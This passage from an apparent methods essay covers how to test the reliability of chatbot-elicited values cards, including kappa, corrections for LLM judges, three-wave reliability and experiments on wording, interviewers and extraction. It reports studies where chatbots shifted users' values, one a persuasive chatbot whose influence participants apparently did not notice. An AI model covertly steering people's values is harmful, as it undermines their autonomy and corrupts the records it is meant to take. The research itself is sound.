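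The decoys have to resemble the real card in style and length, or people will find their own by elimination. This test is harder to pass than an approval question, because a card agreeable enough to suit anyone will not stand out from the decoys. But people may remember a title, or recognise a card they no longer agree with, so the software should also ask which of the six cards best expresses what they care about now.

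Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their card after merging. This does not show that the matching was accurate, because participants rated the merged card and were not asked whether it expressed the same value as the draft it replaced. For a first retest, the best standard is to use blind human judges and also collect the participants' own verdicts. A model can do most of the judging once the team knows how often it is wrong.

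### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose 100 parents do the homework interview twice, and judges sort every card into one of three values.

| First card | Second card: discipline | Second card: curiosity | Second card: family trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 38 | 7 | 5 | 50 |
| Curiosity | 7 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Family trust | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The diagonal shows that 38 + 20 + 12 = 70 people got the same value twice, so raw agreement is 70%. Some of these matches would occur even if people's second cards had nothing to do with their first. Half the cards in each round are about discipline, so a quarter of people would get discipline twice by luck. Adding up all three values gives

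chance agreement = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the cards achieve:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.32 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means the cards match no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always match. With 100 people, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.52 is roughly 0.37 to 0.66.

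Kappa matters most when one value dominates. If 90 of the 100 cards in each round were about discipline and the other two values had five each, chance alone would produce 81.5% agreement. Observed agreement of 85%, which looks high, would then give a kappa of only 0.19.

When people's values are narrow and varied, chance agreement is low, and kappa is close to the raw agreement rate. In 60 conversations where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues found 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. Two unrelated sets of cards with this spread would match at least 8% of the time. A team that does not sort its cards into categories can estimate chance agreement from the pairs of strangers the judges have already rated.

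The full table is worth publishing alongside kappa, because a single figure for all three values would hide differences between them. In this example, 76% of the people whose first card was about discipline got a discipline card again, but only 60% of those whose first card was about family trust got a trust card again.

### Correcting for an imperfect matcher

Now suppose that a model decided which cards match. Human judges have labelled a sample of pairs, and on this sample the model calls 90% of the true matches "same", but also 10% of the true mismatches. Its observed agreement rate is then a mixture of the two:

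observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.10 × (1 − true rate)

If the observed rate is 70%, solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

So the model's mistakes have made the measured agreement lower than the real agreement. With these error rates, the model's estimate is too low when the true rate is above 50% and too high when it is below 50%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade answers. Nobody appears to have tried it on values cards, but the arithmetic is the same.

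The team also has to correct chance agreement. If 38% of pairs of strangers truly match, this model would label about 40% of them "same". With both figures corrected, kappa is (0.75 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or about 0.60.

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the team measured them on 50 true matches and 50 true mismatches, the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend would give a 95% interval of about 61% to 90% for the true agreement rate, compared with 61% to 79% for the uncorrected 70%. In one of their examples, where the model wrongly accepted 30% of bad answers, it took about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than ten points, however many answers the model graded. They suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. When agreement is high, as here, labelling more true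 matches helps most.

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct. Where people disagree about whether two cards express the same value, the correction only adjusts the model's judgments to match whatever rule the labellers followed.

A team comparing two chatbots might measure the matcher's errors on cards from one of them and apply the correction to both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can give badly wrong results. In that study, Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One useful measure of a judge's quality is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. This difference was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both could make the weaker model appear better with high statistical confidence.

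The formula divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies errors in the observed rate. In the homework example the gap is 0.80, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes 1.25 points in the corrected rate. With a gap of 0.20, it would become five points. A team with a matcher that weak should look for a better one before applying the correction.

### Three interviews instead of two

Low agreement between two interviews can mean that people changed or that the process recorded them inaccurately. Valera explains that a retest can't separate these causes because it gives only one correlation for two unknowns. A third interview makes it possible to estimate both, using a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969.

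The method needs scores or yes/no items. For example, a judge could score each transcript from 0 to 10 for how much the parent cares about discipline, or record whether the card mentions it. Hout and Hastings (2012) applied the method to the General Social Survey in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, and similarly turned marital status into items such as "married or not".

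Call the reliability of the scores *R*, and let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the stability of people's true scores from one interview to the next, meaning the correlation between them. Measurement error weakens every observed correlation by the factor *R*, and real change weakens it further:

r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

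R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between interviews 1 and 2, 0.60 between 2 and 3, and 0.50 between 1 and 3. The reliability is then 0.60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72, and the stability over each interval is 0.60 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.83.

Two extreme cases show why this works. If people had not changed at all, the first and third interviews would correlate as strongly as neighbouring ones, at 0.60, and all the disagreement would be error. If the scores contained no error, change would build up over the two intervals and the correlation would drop to 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The observed 0.50 lies between these values, so the disagreement comes from both error and real change. The *heise* function, described in R Documentation, does the calculation for any three rounds of data.

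Hout and Hastings used interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found a median reliability of 0.92 for factual questions, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. A question close to the homework scenario, whether people would rather children think for themselves or obey, had a reliability of 0.82, but questions about the importance of single traits in children were much less reliable. These are fixed survey questions, so a free conversation could easily be less reliable.

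The method rests on three assumptions that a value interview could break:

- The interview is equally reliable each time. If it isn't, Hout and Hastings note, the formula gives the reliability of the middle interview.
- Errors in different interviews are unrelated. If people remember an inaccurate card and repeat it, the errors are related. Memory is probably strongest between neighbouring interviews, in which case the formula will overstate reliability.
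- What people care about at the third interview depends on the first only through the second. A parent who tries out a new value and then goes back to the old one breaks this assumption. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession did the same to their employment questions, because people who had lost a job by 2008 may have been likelier to find work by 2010 than people who had not been working in 2006 either.

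*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) found that even small violations of the last assumption can bias the estimate badly, and that estimates can be very imprecise when true scores are unstable. In the example above, if the correlation between the first and third interviews had been 0.45, the reliability would have been 0.80. With 100 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Even with a national survey, Hout and Hastings got reliabilities of nearly 1.1 for five items and 10.0 for another, although the maximum is 1. A team with one or two hundred participants can use the method to see whether real change is large or small, but should not rely on the second decimal place.

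The estimate can also be low because the thing being measured changes between waves, even if each measurement is accurate. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used a four-wave version to study how many articles 240 chemists published each year, as counted in a citation index. The model fitted the data very well but gave a reliability of about 0.64, which would mean that errors in the index made up more than a third of the variation. Hargens and colleagues found this hard to believe. They added counts from a second index and concluded that each chemist had a fairly steady propensity to publish, around which the yearly output rose and fell. On this reading, the index measured the articles published that year accurately (0.94) but measured the propensity much less well (0.64). The data alone could not confirm this, since another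 model fitted equally well, though its estimates were implausible.

Values cards may have the same ambiguity. A card can accurately record what a parent cared about one day without reflecting what they usually care about, and Heise's method could count that passing concern as error. Organisers therefore have to decide which of the two they want to measure, and ask for it clearly. In household surveys from seven countries, *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* found that asking about health "currently" or "in general" led to different reliabilities. A retest is the wrong check for passing concerns. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis* notes, in discussing a psychiatric screening scale, that high retest correlations should not be expected for traits that depend strongly on the situation.

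### Which changes are errors

Some people would object that a different card in the second interview may be an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people's values improve as they face new situations and notice what they had overlooked. They write that averaging values would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They draw on two philosophers. Charles Taylor describes moral learning as "epistemic gain", in which a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one. Ruth Chang describes more comprehensive values, which show how to balance two concerns that seemed to conflict.

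They call a value wiser than another, in a given context, if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one. Suppose a parent talks about discipline in the first interview and curiosity in the second. The parent may have realised that the point of discipline was to give their son a sense of achievement, and that curiosity would do this more surely. A retest would count the change as a mismatch, lowering the measured agreement even though the process had helped the parent to think.

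The opposing view is that changes in people's values matter because a developer collects value cards on particular dates, trains a system on them and may then use it for months. If people's values change within days, the system's behaviour depends on when the interviews took place, and nobody can justify choosing those dates over others. This remains a problem even if the changes are improvements, because a value that has just improved may soon improve again.

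When a person's preference changes, a system could follow the earlier preference, the later one, a combination or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the preference changed. If people are learning, later answers deserve more weight. If the changes are noise, a method that tolerates noisy answers is better, because always taking the latest answer just replaces one random draw with another. They also warn that people will trust a system less if it misses genuine changes in their moral views.

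A study with three interviews could collect much of the evidence needed to tell learning from noise:

- Learning should often have a direction. In the table of 100 parents, seven people moved from discipline to curiosity and seven moved back, which is what noise would produce. If 12 of the 14 had moved towards curiosity, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since so lopsided a split in either direction has a probability of about 1 in 80. But a one-way movement could also come from a chatbot that favours curiosity.
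- Learning should last. A parent who goes from discipline to curiosity and stays there in the third interview fits the idea of a gain better than one who goes back.
- People who have learned something should prefer the new value. Some days after the second interview, the team can show participants both cards in random order, without dates, and ask which is wiser and why. If the changes were noise, they would choose the later card about half the time.
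- Learning should increase with time and experience, while noise should be just as large after two days as after a month. In the larger kidney study, models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Real change may therefore have played some part, but most of the disagreement had little to do with elapsed time.

None of these tests is decisive alone, because a persuasive chatbot could also produce lasting changes that people prefer. Randomly choosing who reads the voting stories helps, because if only the readers move towards the "wiser" card, the stories caused the move. The organisers then have to ask whether the stories taught people something or merely influenced them.

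Noise is the better default explanation for changes within two weeks. Taylor and Chang describe how people come to hold better values, but their accounts give no reason to expect people to switch back and forth within days. However, the evidence for noise comes mostly from quick choices and ratings, and an interview that makes people reflect may produce more learning. Organisers can therefore count a change as learning if it lasts and the person prefers the new card in a blind comparison, and treat other short-term changes as error. Repeating the whole process every year or two would detect slower changes. If most people whose cards changed prefer the later one, the organisers should interview everyone twice and use the second card.

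## Testing whether wording and the chatbot change the answer

To detect a bias such as a leading word in the scenario or a tendency of the chatbot, the team has to change one part of the interview and keep everything else the same. A retest under identical conditions can't reveal such a bias because it is present both times.

The opening message, the follow-up questions and the interviewer each need a separate test. In each test, everyone first does the standard interview. The software then randomly assigns half to repeat it and half to do a changed version. The group that repeats the standard interview shows how often cards change even when the interview stays the same. If 70% of that group get matching cards, compared with 60% of those who get the changed version, the change has lowered agreement by ten percentage points.

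The team should also compare how common each value is in the two groups. If agreement falls but the mix of values stays the same, the change has mostly added random error, much of which cancels out in a large sample. If the mix changes, the group result depends on a choice the organisers made.

| Part tested | What the software assigns at random | What stays fixed | Result that shows a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
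| Opening message | The original message, or a rewording with the same facts | Chatbot, instructions, rules for follow-ups | The rewording produces fewer matching cards or a different mix of values |
| Follow-up questions | Free follow-ups or a fixed list; or different kinds of follow-up | Opening message, word for word; chatbot | The mix of values depends on the kind of question, or free follow-ups produce fewer matches |
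| Interviewer | Another model, other instructions, voice instead of text, or a person, one at a time | Opening message and interview guide | The mix of values depends on the interviewer, or matches are rarer after a switch |

Comparing match rates takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, a team needs about 360 people in each group. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 95 in each group. Comparing the mix of values takes less work because it needs only one interview per person. A project that already plans to interview 500 people can give half of them a reworded message. If about half the cards concern discipline, the project could estimate the effect of the wording on that share to within about nine percentage points.

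### Rewording the opening message

Some rewordings change only how the interview measures a value, while others change the question, so a different value may be the right answer. Suppose 1,400 parents do the homework interview, and the software then randomly assigns 350 of them to each of four versions of the second interview. The results here are invented.

| Second interview | Opening message | Same value as before | Cards about discipline |
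|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How can I get my 10-year-old son to behave properly? He refuses to do his homework and spends his time at the computer. | 70% | 50% |
| First paraphrase | My son is 10. He won't do his homework and spends his time at the computer. How do I get him to behave properly? | 68% | 51% |
| Second paraphrase | How can I stop my 10-year-old son misbehaving? He refuses to do his homework and spends his time at the computer. | 58% | 64% |
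| Changed premise | The original message, but the son is 16. | 45% | 30% |

With the first paraphrase, the match rate is two points lower, with a 95% interval from a loss of nine points to a gain of five, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The second paraphrase states the same facts, yet agreement falls by 12 points and many more cards concern discipline.

The low match rate for the 16-year-old is acceptable, because a parent may reasonably care more about independence at 16 than at 10. It would be worrying if the new age made no difference, because the interview might then be recording a general attitude to children, or a value the chatbot tends to suggest, whatever the message said.

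McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) used a similar rule to choose experiments for their meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They studied valence framing, which means describing the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. They excluded experiments that changed the facts, for example by putting 15 workers in danger instead of 5. Two of the researchers had to agree on every study.

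Applying such a rule to a value interview takes judgement. Someone could argue that "misbehaving" accuses the boy of something, so the second paraphrase asks a different question. McDonald and colleagues note a similar debate about whether frames with equivalent meanings also convey the same information. The team should settle this before collecting data, by asking people outside the project whether the two messages give a reader reason to care about different things. Otherwise, the team can excuse any bad result by saying that the question had changed.

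### How much framing and order matter in moral judgement

No one appears to have tested reworded messages in chatbot value interviews, so the best evidence comes from moral psychology. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 framing experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each frame to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced it to 0.22. If half the participants choose an option under one frame, roughly 59% would choose it under the other with an effect of 0.22, and about 69% with an effect of 0.50. The corrected figure is safer to rely on, and a bias of that size would still matter to a group result.

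The difference between two groups' answers can understate how many people would change their answer if the wording changed. In the best-known framing experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman, two groups chose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the group told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. In the group told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% did. The share of people who would have switched between the two versions could be anywhere from 50%, if they all switched in the same direction, to 94%, if nobody would have chosen the certain option both times.

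This problem underlies a dispute about how reliable moral intuitions are. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed earlier experiments and reached a fairly favourable conclusion. McDonald and colleagues say this conclusion rested on an estimate that about 80% of the intuitions did not change, made by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. They object that this method hides differences between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, also argue that separate groups cannot show the extent of framing effects, and they gave the same people both versions. A value project needs the same design to assess individual cards and not just the group's mix of values.

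The order in which people receive information or answer questions can also affect their judgements. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* defines an order effect as a change in judgement about a scenario caused by its place in a sequence. The experiment in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied order within a single case. Some participants learned what a person had intended and then what harm resulted, while others learned of the harm first. The experiment also varied whether participants judged the wrongness of the act or the punishment first. The results included a recency effect, in which later information counts for more, and a transfer effect, in which the first judgement influences the next.

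The homework message mentions the computer last, so it may produce more cards about screens than a version that mentions the homework last. If participants discuss several scenarios, the software should randomise their order. Otherwise, the earlier scenarios will influence every card about the last one.

### What happens when a language model rewords the questions

A language model can write dozens of paraphrases of a question in a minute, but some will change its meaning. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, Yun, Arjmand and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and GPT-3 write 178 variants of the questions in an eight-question depression scale. After a psychologist filtered the variants and the team removed potentially dangerous questions, 67 remained.

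An animated character then asked 105 people the questions once a day for two weeks. One randomly chosen group always heard the standard wording. Two other groups heard randomly chosen variants, and one of these groups also heard jokes and small talk. Everyone chose from a fixed set of answers. At the end, all participants took a different, established depression questionnaire.

Yun and colleagues conclude that the variants remained reliable and valid. In every group, scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the other questionnaire. But the eight questions were less internally consistent with the variants, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.65 compared with 0.76. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reworded scale would need about 14 questions instead of 8 to reach 0.76.

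The reason may be that some variants changed the original meaning, even after the psychologist's review. One variant of "how often have you felt depressed?" asked about changes in sleep patterns, and one of "how often have you felt worthless?" asked whether people had felt like a burden to others. Both are related to depression, but someone can sleep badly without feeling depressed. Such differences partly average out in an eight-question scale, but a value interview has one opening message and produces one card, so a single bad paraphrase could change the result. The study supports using a language model to draft paraphrases, as long as a person checks each one.

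### Changing the follow-up questions

To test the follow-ups, the team has to stop the chatbot from rewording the opening message. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software of the same name, designed for research interviews, that makes this possible. The software can ask the main questions exactly as the researchers wrote them while a language model generates the follow-ups and a separate model determines when there have been enough. It can also assign participants automatically to different versions of an interview.

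One useful experiment would compare the kinds of question the chatbot asks in Moral Graph Elicitation. After the same opening message, the chatbot would ask a random half of the parents for a story from their own lives and the other half about someone they admire. The first question may bring up what people have done, and the second their ideals. If half the cards in the first group concern family trust but only a fifth in the second do, the card depends heavily on which question the chatbot picks.

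A second experiment would compare free follow-ups with a fixed list of questions. If parents with the fixed list get matching cards 80% of the time and parents with free follow-ups 70%, the chatbot's improvisation accounts for about ten points of disagreement. Higher agreement wouldn't prove that the fixed list is better, because questions that ignore what a parent has just said may lead to the same shallow answer twice. The team should therefore also ask participants which card more fully expresses what they care about.

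Both versions need a limit on the number of follow-ups. In the text interviews about migration described in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), people's answers kept getting shorter after about the tenth exchange. If the chatbot asks the important question late, it may get a tired answer.

### How a chat without advice shifted people's values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides the best evidence that a chatbot can affect the values it is supposed to record. The researchers tested whether people's values shift when a chatbot helps them think but doesn't recommend anything. In one sitting, 200 American adults each went through three phases. In each phase, they read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

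The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, someone has been offered a better job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling has signed a lease two hours away. The order of the dilemmas varied from person to person.

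Only the second phase involved AI. Three groups of 50 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or argue for particular values. Every conversation began with the same question about the main things worth weighing. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that the same three models had helped to produce. It restated considerations already in the dilemma.

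The questionnaire was a version of Schwartz's. It describes people in short portraits, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Rahman and colleagues split the 57 portraits into three parallel forms of 19, so nobody saw the same portrait twice. Seven portraits on each form express a personal focus, such as independence, pleasure and achievement. Ten express a social focus, such as security, tradition and care for others. The main outcome was

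personal focus = average rating of the 7 personal portraits − average rating of the 10 social portraits

Before the chats, all four groups leaned slightly towards the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. Immediately after the chats, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. As a rough illustration, if scores are normally distributed around an average of −0.4, a shift of 0.4 raises the share of people on the personal side from just under a third to a half.

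Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others. How favourably they rated the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their answers changed, so asking participants whether a chatbot seemed good or trustworthy is a poor way to detect its influence.

By the next task, with a new dilemma and no AI, the difference from the control group was close to zero, between −0.06 and +0.08. It shrank partly because the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and partly because the control group's rose by 0.11. The control group had also moved during the second phase, about a third as far as the chat groups and in a different direction. Without a control group, the researchers would have counted some of this drift as an effect of the chats or missed part of the return toward the control group's scores.

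The average drift doesn't show how consistent individuals were. A separate preliminary study, in which 100 people completed all three forms with no chat in between, gives a better idea. The reliability of a single form ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the four broad groups of values. Some of the change in any one person's score is therefore due to the form. As a result, the experiment can show that a group moved but not which people did.

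Rahman and colleagues can't tell which part of the conversation caused the shift. In the second phase, people who chatted spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer than people who read the text, so extra time to think may explain some of it. The chatbot could also raise considerations that weren't in the fixed text. A team testing an interviewer should give the control group fixed written questions that take about as long to answer as the chat.

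### What this means for a value recorded in the chat

In a value interview, the chatbot drafts the card from the conversation and the participant approves it a minute later, when the effect that Rahman and colleagues found would be strongest. If the interview has a similar effect, many cards will reflect what the conversation made prominent, and participants may care slightly more about something else by the next day.

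A retest would not reveal this, and a larger sample would not average it out. In the experiment, each model gave different people very similar replies, averaging about 0.89 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The participants' messages averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

Still, the results may not fully apply to a value interviewer. The chatbot in the experiment offered things to consider, while an interviewer mostly asks about the participant's own experience and so may introduce less of its own material. The questionnaire also measured broad values, which may be easier or harder to change than a person's view of one homework problem. These differences are reasons to run the experiment with a value interviewer. Until someone does, organisers should not assume that a neutral prompt produces a neutral interview.

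Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the interaction, independently of it, or again later. For a values card, the simplest version is to ask people to write two or three sentences about what matters in the scenario before the chatbot says anything. Judges can then compare the cards with these texts. If 30% of parents write about discipline but 50% of the cards concern it, the conversation or the card-writing step has changed the result. Writing first may influence the chat, so only a random half of the participants should do it.

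The team can also delay the final decision for a random half of the participants. The first half choose between their own card and a few alternatives straight after the interview, and the other half do so the next day. If the second group choose their own card less often, some of the first group's agreement depended on the conversation being fresh, although the second group may also have forgotten the reasons for their card.

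### When a chatbot tries to persuade

Effects can last longer when a chatbot is meant to change people's minds. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. Participants had a five-minute chat after each rating. In four of these chats, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the person's rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. The other four were about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

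Two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again.

| Chat | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive and the unrelated chats about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them.

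The size of the effect is uncertain because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on a second attempt anyway (regression to the mean). The average for the unrelated chats would look steady despite this movement, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings would partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation, but randomly choosing the direction of the argument for each rating would have been a cleaner test.

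The unrelated chats gave people no reason to rethink their moral views, so the small changes after them do not show that a neutral value interview is harmless. Rahman and colleagues used a closer comparison and found a short-lived shift. Both results can be right, because arguments about a particular act may still influence people when they judge that act again, while a general conversation may only bring some values to mind for a few minutes. A chatbot that starts arguing with participants, even by accident, is the bigger danger because a delay may not undo its influence.

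### Changing the model or its instructions

Having a second chatbot interview the same people detects a bias in the first only if the two models differ. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people in almost the same direction and by similar amounts. A team that compared cards from any two of them could find close agreement and miss a shift that both had caused. To detect that shift, the team would need a third group answering the fixed written questions.

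Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports two experiments in which people talked with a chatbot that stressed either duties and rules or the best overall outcome. People's moral views moved towards their chatbot's principles, and most of the effect remained two weeks later. No one would deliberately instruct a value interviewer this way, but examples in its prompt could have a milder effect. If the prompt's only sample card is about respecting someone's independence, the team should replace it with a card about duty in a random subset of interviews and see whether the mix of values changes.

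Instructions that worked with one model can also stop working with another. Wuttke and colleagues had designed their interviewer for GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. In trial runs, the newer model had trouble keeping the conversation focused and asked too many follow-ups, so they went back to GPT-4o. Current models may handle the same prompt well, but a team that changes models partway through a project can't assume the interview has stayed the same. It should randomly assign some participants to each model during the changeover and, if the cards differ, avoid pooling them.

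### Human interviewers, and voice or text

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window and followed the same guide on times when the students had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI was a small open model, far weaker than current leading ones. The researchers analyzed 41 interviews, after discarding four from the first day because the AI had malfunctioned.

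The interviews took about the same time in both groups, with medians of 28 and 29 minutes, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans asked 14. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question, compared with 39 for a person. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the AI, though their individual answers tended to be shorter. Answers were almost always relevant in both groups. Specificity ratings averaged 3.6 out of 5 with the AI and 3.8 with the humans, and the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped at least one question, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did.

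These results show that an AI interviewer can collect usable answers. They don't show whether students would have told a human the same things, because Guven and colleagues compared the quality of the answers, not their content. A useful experiment for a value project would keep this design but compare the cards. The same model would write cards for both groups from transcripts that don't identify the interviewer as human or AI. If the mix of values differs, the interviewer is the likely cause, although participants who know they are talking to a machine may also choose to reveal different things.

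A difference between chatbot and human interviews would not prove that the chatbot is at fault, because human interviewers have biases too. For instance, people may hide an unpopular view on abortion from a human. For this reason, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists sensitive subjects among the cases where these interviewers may be especially useful. It also recommends them where follow-up questions are not crucial, but follow-up questions are important in a value interview.

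Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a spoken AI interview, a typed one or a choice between the two. People who spoke produced about twice as many words as those who typed (an average of 609 compared with 300), in shorter and simpler sentences. A card-writing model would have more text to draw on from a spoken interview, but also more passing remarks that it could mistake for values. The voice and text systems also ran on different models, and only the voice system allowed interruptions, so Wuttke and colleagues present the results as a comparison of two complete systems.

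The final analysis covers only 571 people. About a quarter of participants were left out because the software could not match their interview to their survey, and others did not finish, especially those assigned to voice. Most people who had a choice picked text. When more people leave one group than the other, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike, and a different mix of values may only reflect who stayed. A team comparing voice and text should give everyone a short value questionnaire before assignment, so it can check whether people who abandoned the voice interview had different values from those who finished it.

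## Checking the step from transcript to value statement

A parent could say exactly the same things in two interviews and receive two different cards, because a language model selects which remarks go on the card. A team can measure this variation using stored transcripts, without interviewing anyone again.

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full conversation from their trial, about the Christian girl considering an abortion. The participant cited God's commandment against killing and recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions then, that she thinks about how others would feel, and that the Bible helps her decide.

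GPT-4 turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence". It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit religious beliefs, the consequences of not following those beliefs, and situations where they guide decisions. The card leaves out other people's feelings, and the participant never mentioned loyalty or blessing. She returned to her faith repeatedly, so the card is a fair choice, but a second run on the same transcript could have produced a card about considering everyone a decision affects.

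### Running the extraction again

The basic test takes a hundred or so transcripts and runs each one through the same prompt and model ten times. Judges then sort the cards by value, using the same matching rule as for a repeat interview. Suppose that ten runs on one parent's transcript give seven cards about discipline, two about curiosity and one about family trust. Ten cards make 45 pairs, of which 21 match on discipline and one on curiosity:

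agreement between runs = (21 + 1) ÷ 45 ≈ 49%

So two runs agree only about half the time, even though 70% of the cards concern discipline. The extraction's agreement rate is how often two runs agree, averaged over all the transcripts. If that rate is 85%, a participant who repeated every word would still get a different card 15% of the time. In a project where 30% of people get a different card at their second interview, the extraction alone could then account for about half of the mismatches.

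No one appears to have published this test for values cards. The nearest evidence comes from "coding", in which researchers label passages of text, usually with labels defined in a codebook. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), each of four models coded the same material twice under identical conditions. A model's two runs matched exactly between 71.1% and 99.2% of the time, depending on the model. Kappas ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1, higher than the agreement between human coders. These figures are close to a best case, because the researchers supplied a complete codebook and chose settings that made the models as predictable as possible.

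Other results vary more between runs. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt ten times and compared every run with human labels. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, so a team that ran it only once could have reported either figure.

Writing a card is a freer task than choosing from a list. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025), models found their own themes in the transcript of one interview about art therapy, with six runs per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a high average kappa of 0.907, but each of its six "consensus" themes appeared in only 50% to 83% of the runs. One transcript is little evidence, but this variation especially affects a process that stores a single card per interview, because a theme that is missing from some runs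 may be the one on the card.

Running the extraction several times and keeping the most common result reduces random variation. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), two small models coded each of 100 comments 50 times, and five repetitions were enough for fairly stable results. A value project could generate five drafts and keep the value that most of them express. If the drafts split two, two and one, the team should record that the transcript supports more than one card. Few researchers seem to check for this. *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025), a review of 12 studies, cites only three for running the same prompt repeatedly on the same content.

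Running a model many times does not remove a bias that affects every run. In the psychological safety study, human coders found 50 passages in which people expressed concerns. Three models found between 32 and 37 with one prompt, and between 37 and 43 with another. A majority vote over many runs would probably have missed mostly the same passages as a single run.

### Changing the prompt or the model

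A team can detect some of these biases by giving the same transcripts to a different model. The two models may disagree even about whether a text expresses a value. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini sorted the same morals, which people had written for stories, into Schwartz's ten basic values. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. The 97% share of trial participants who arrived at a values card may therefore partly reflect how readily GPT-4 finds a value in what people say.

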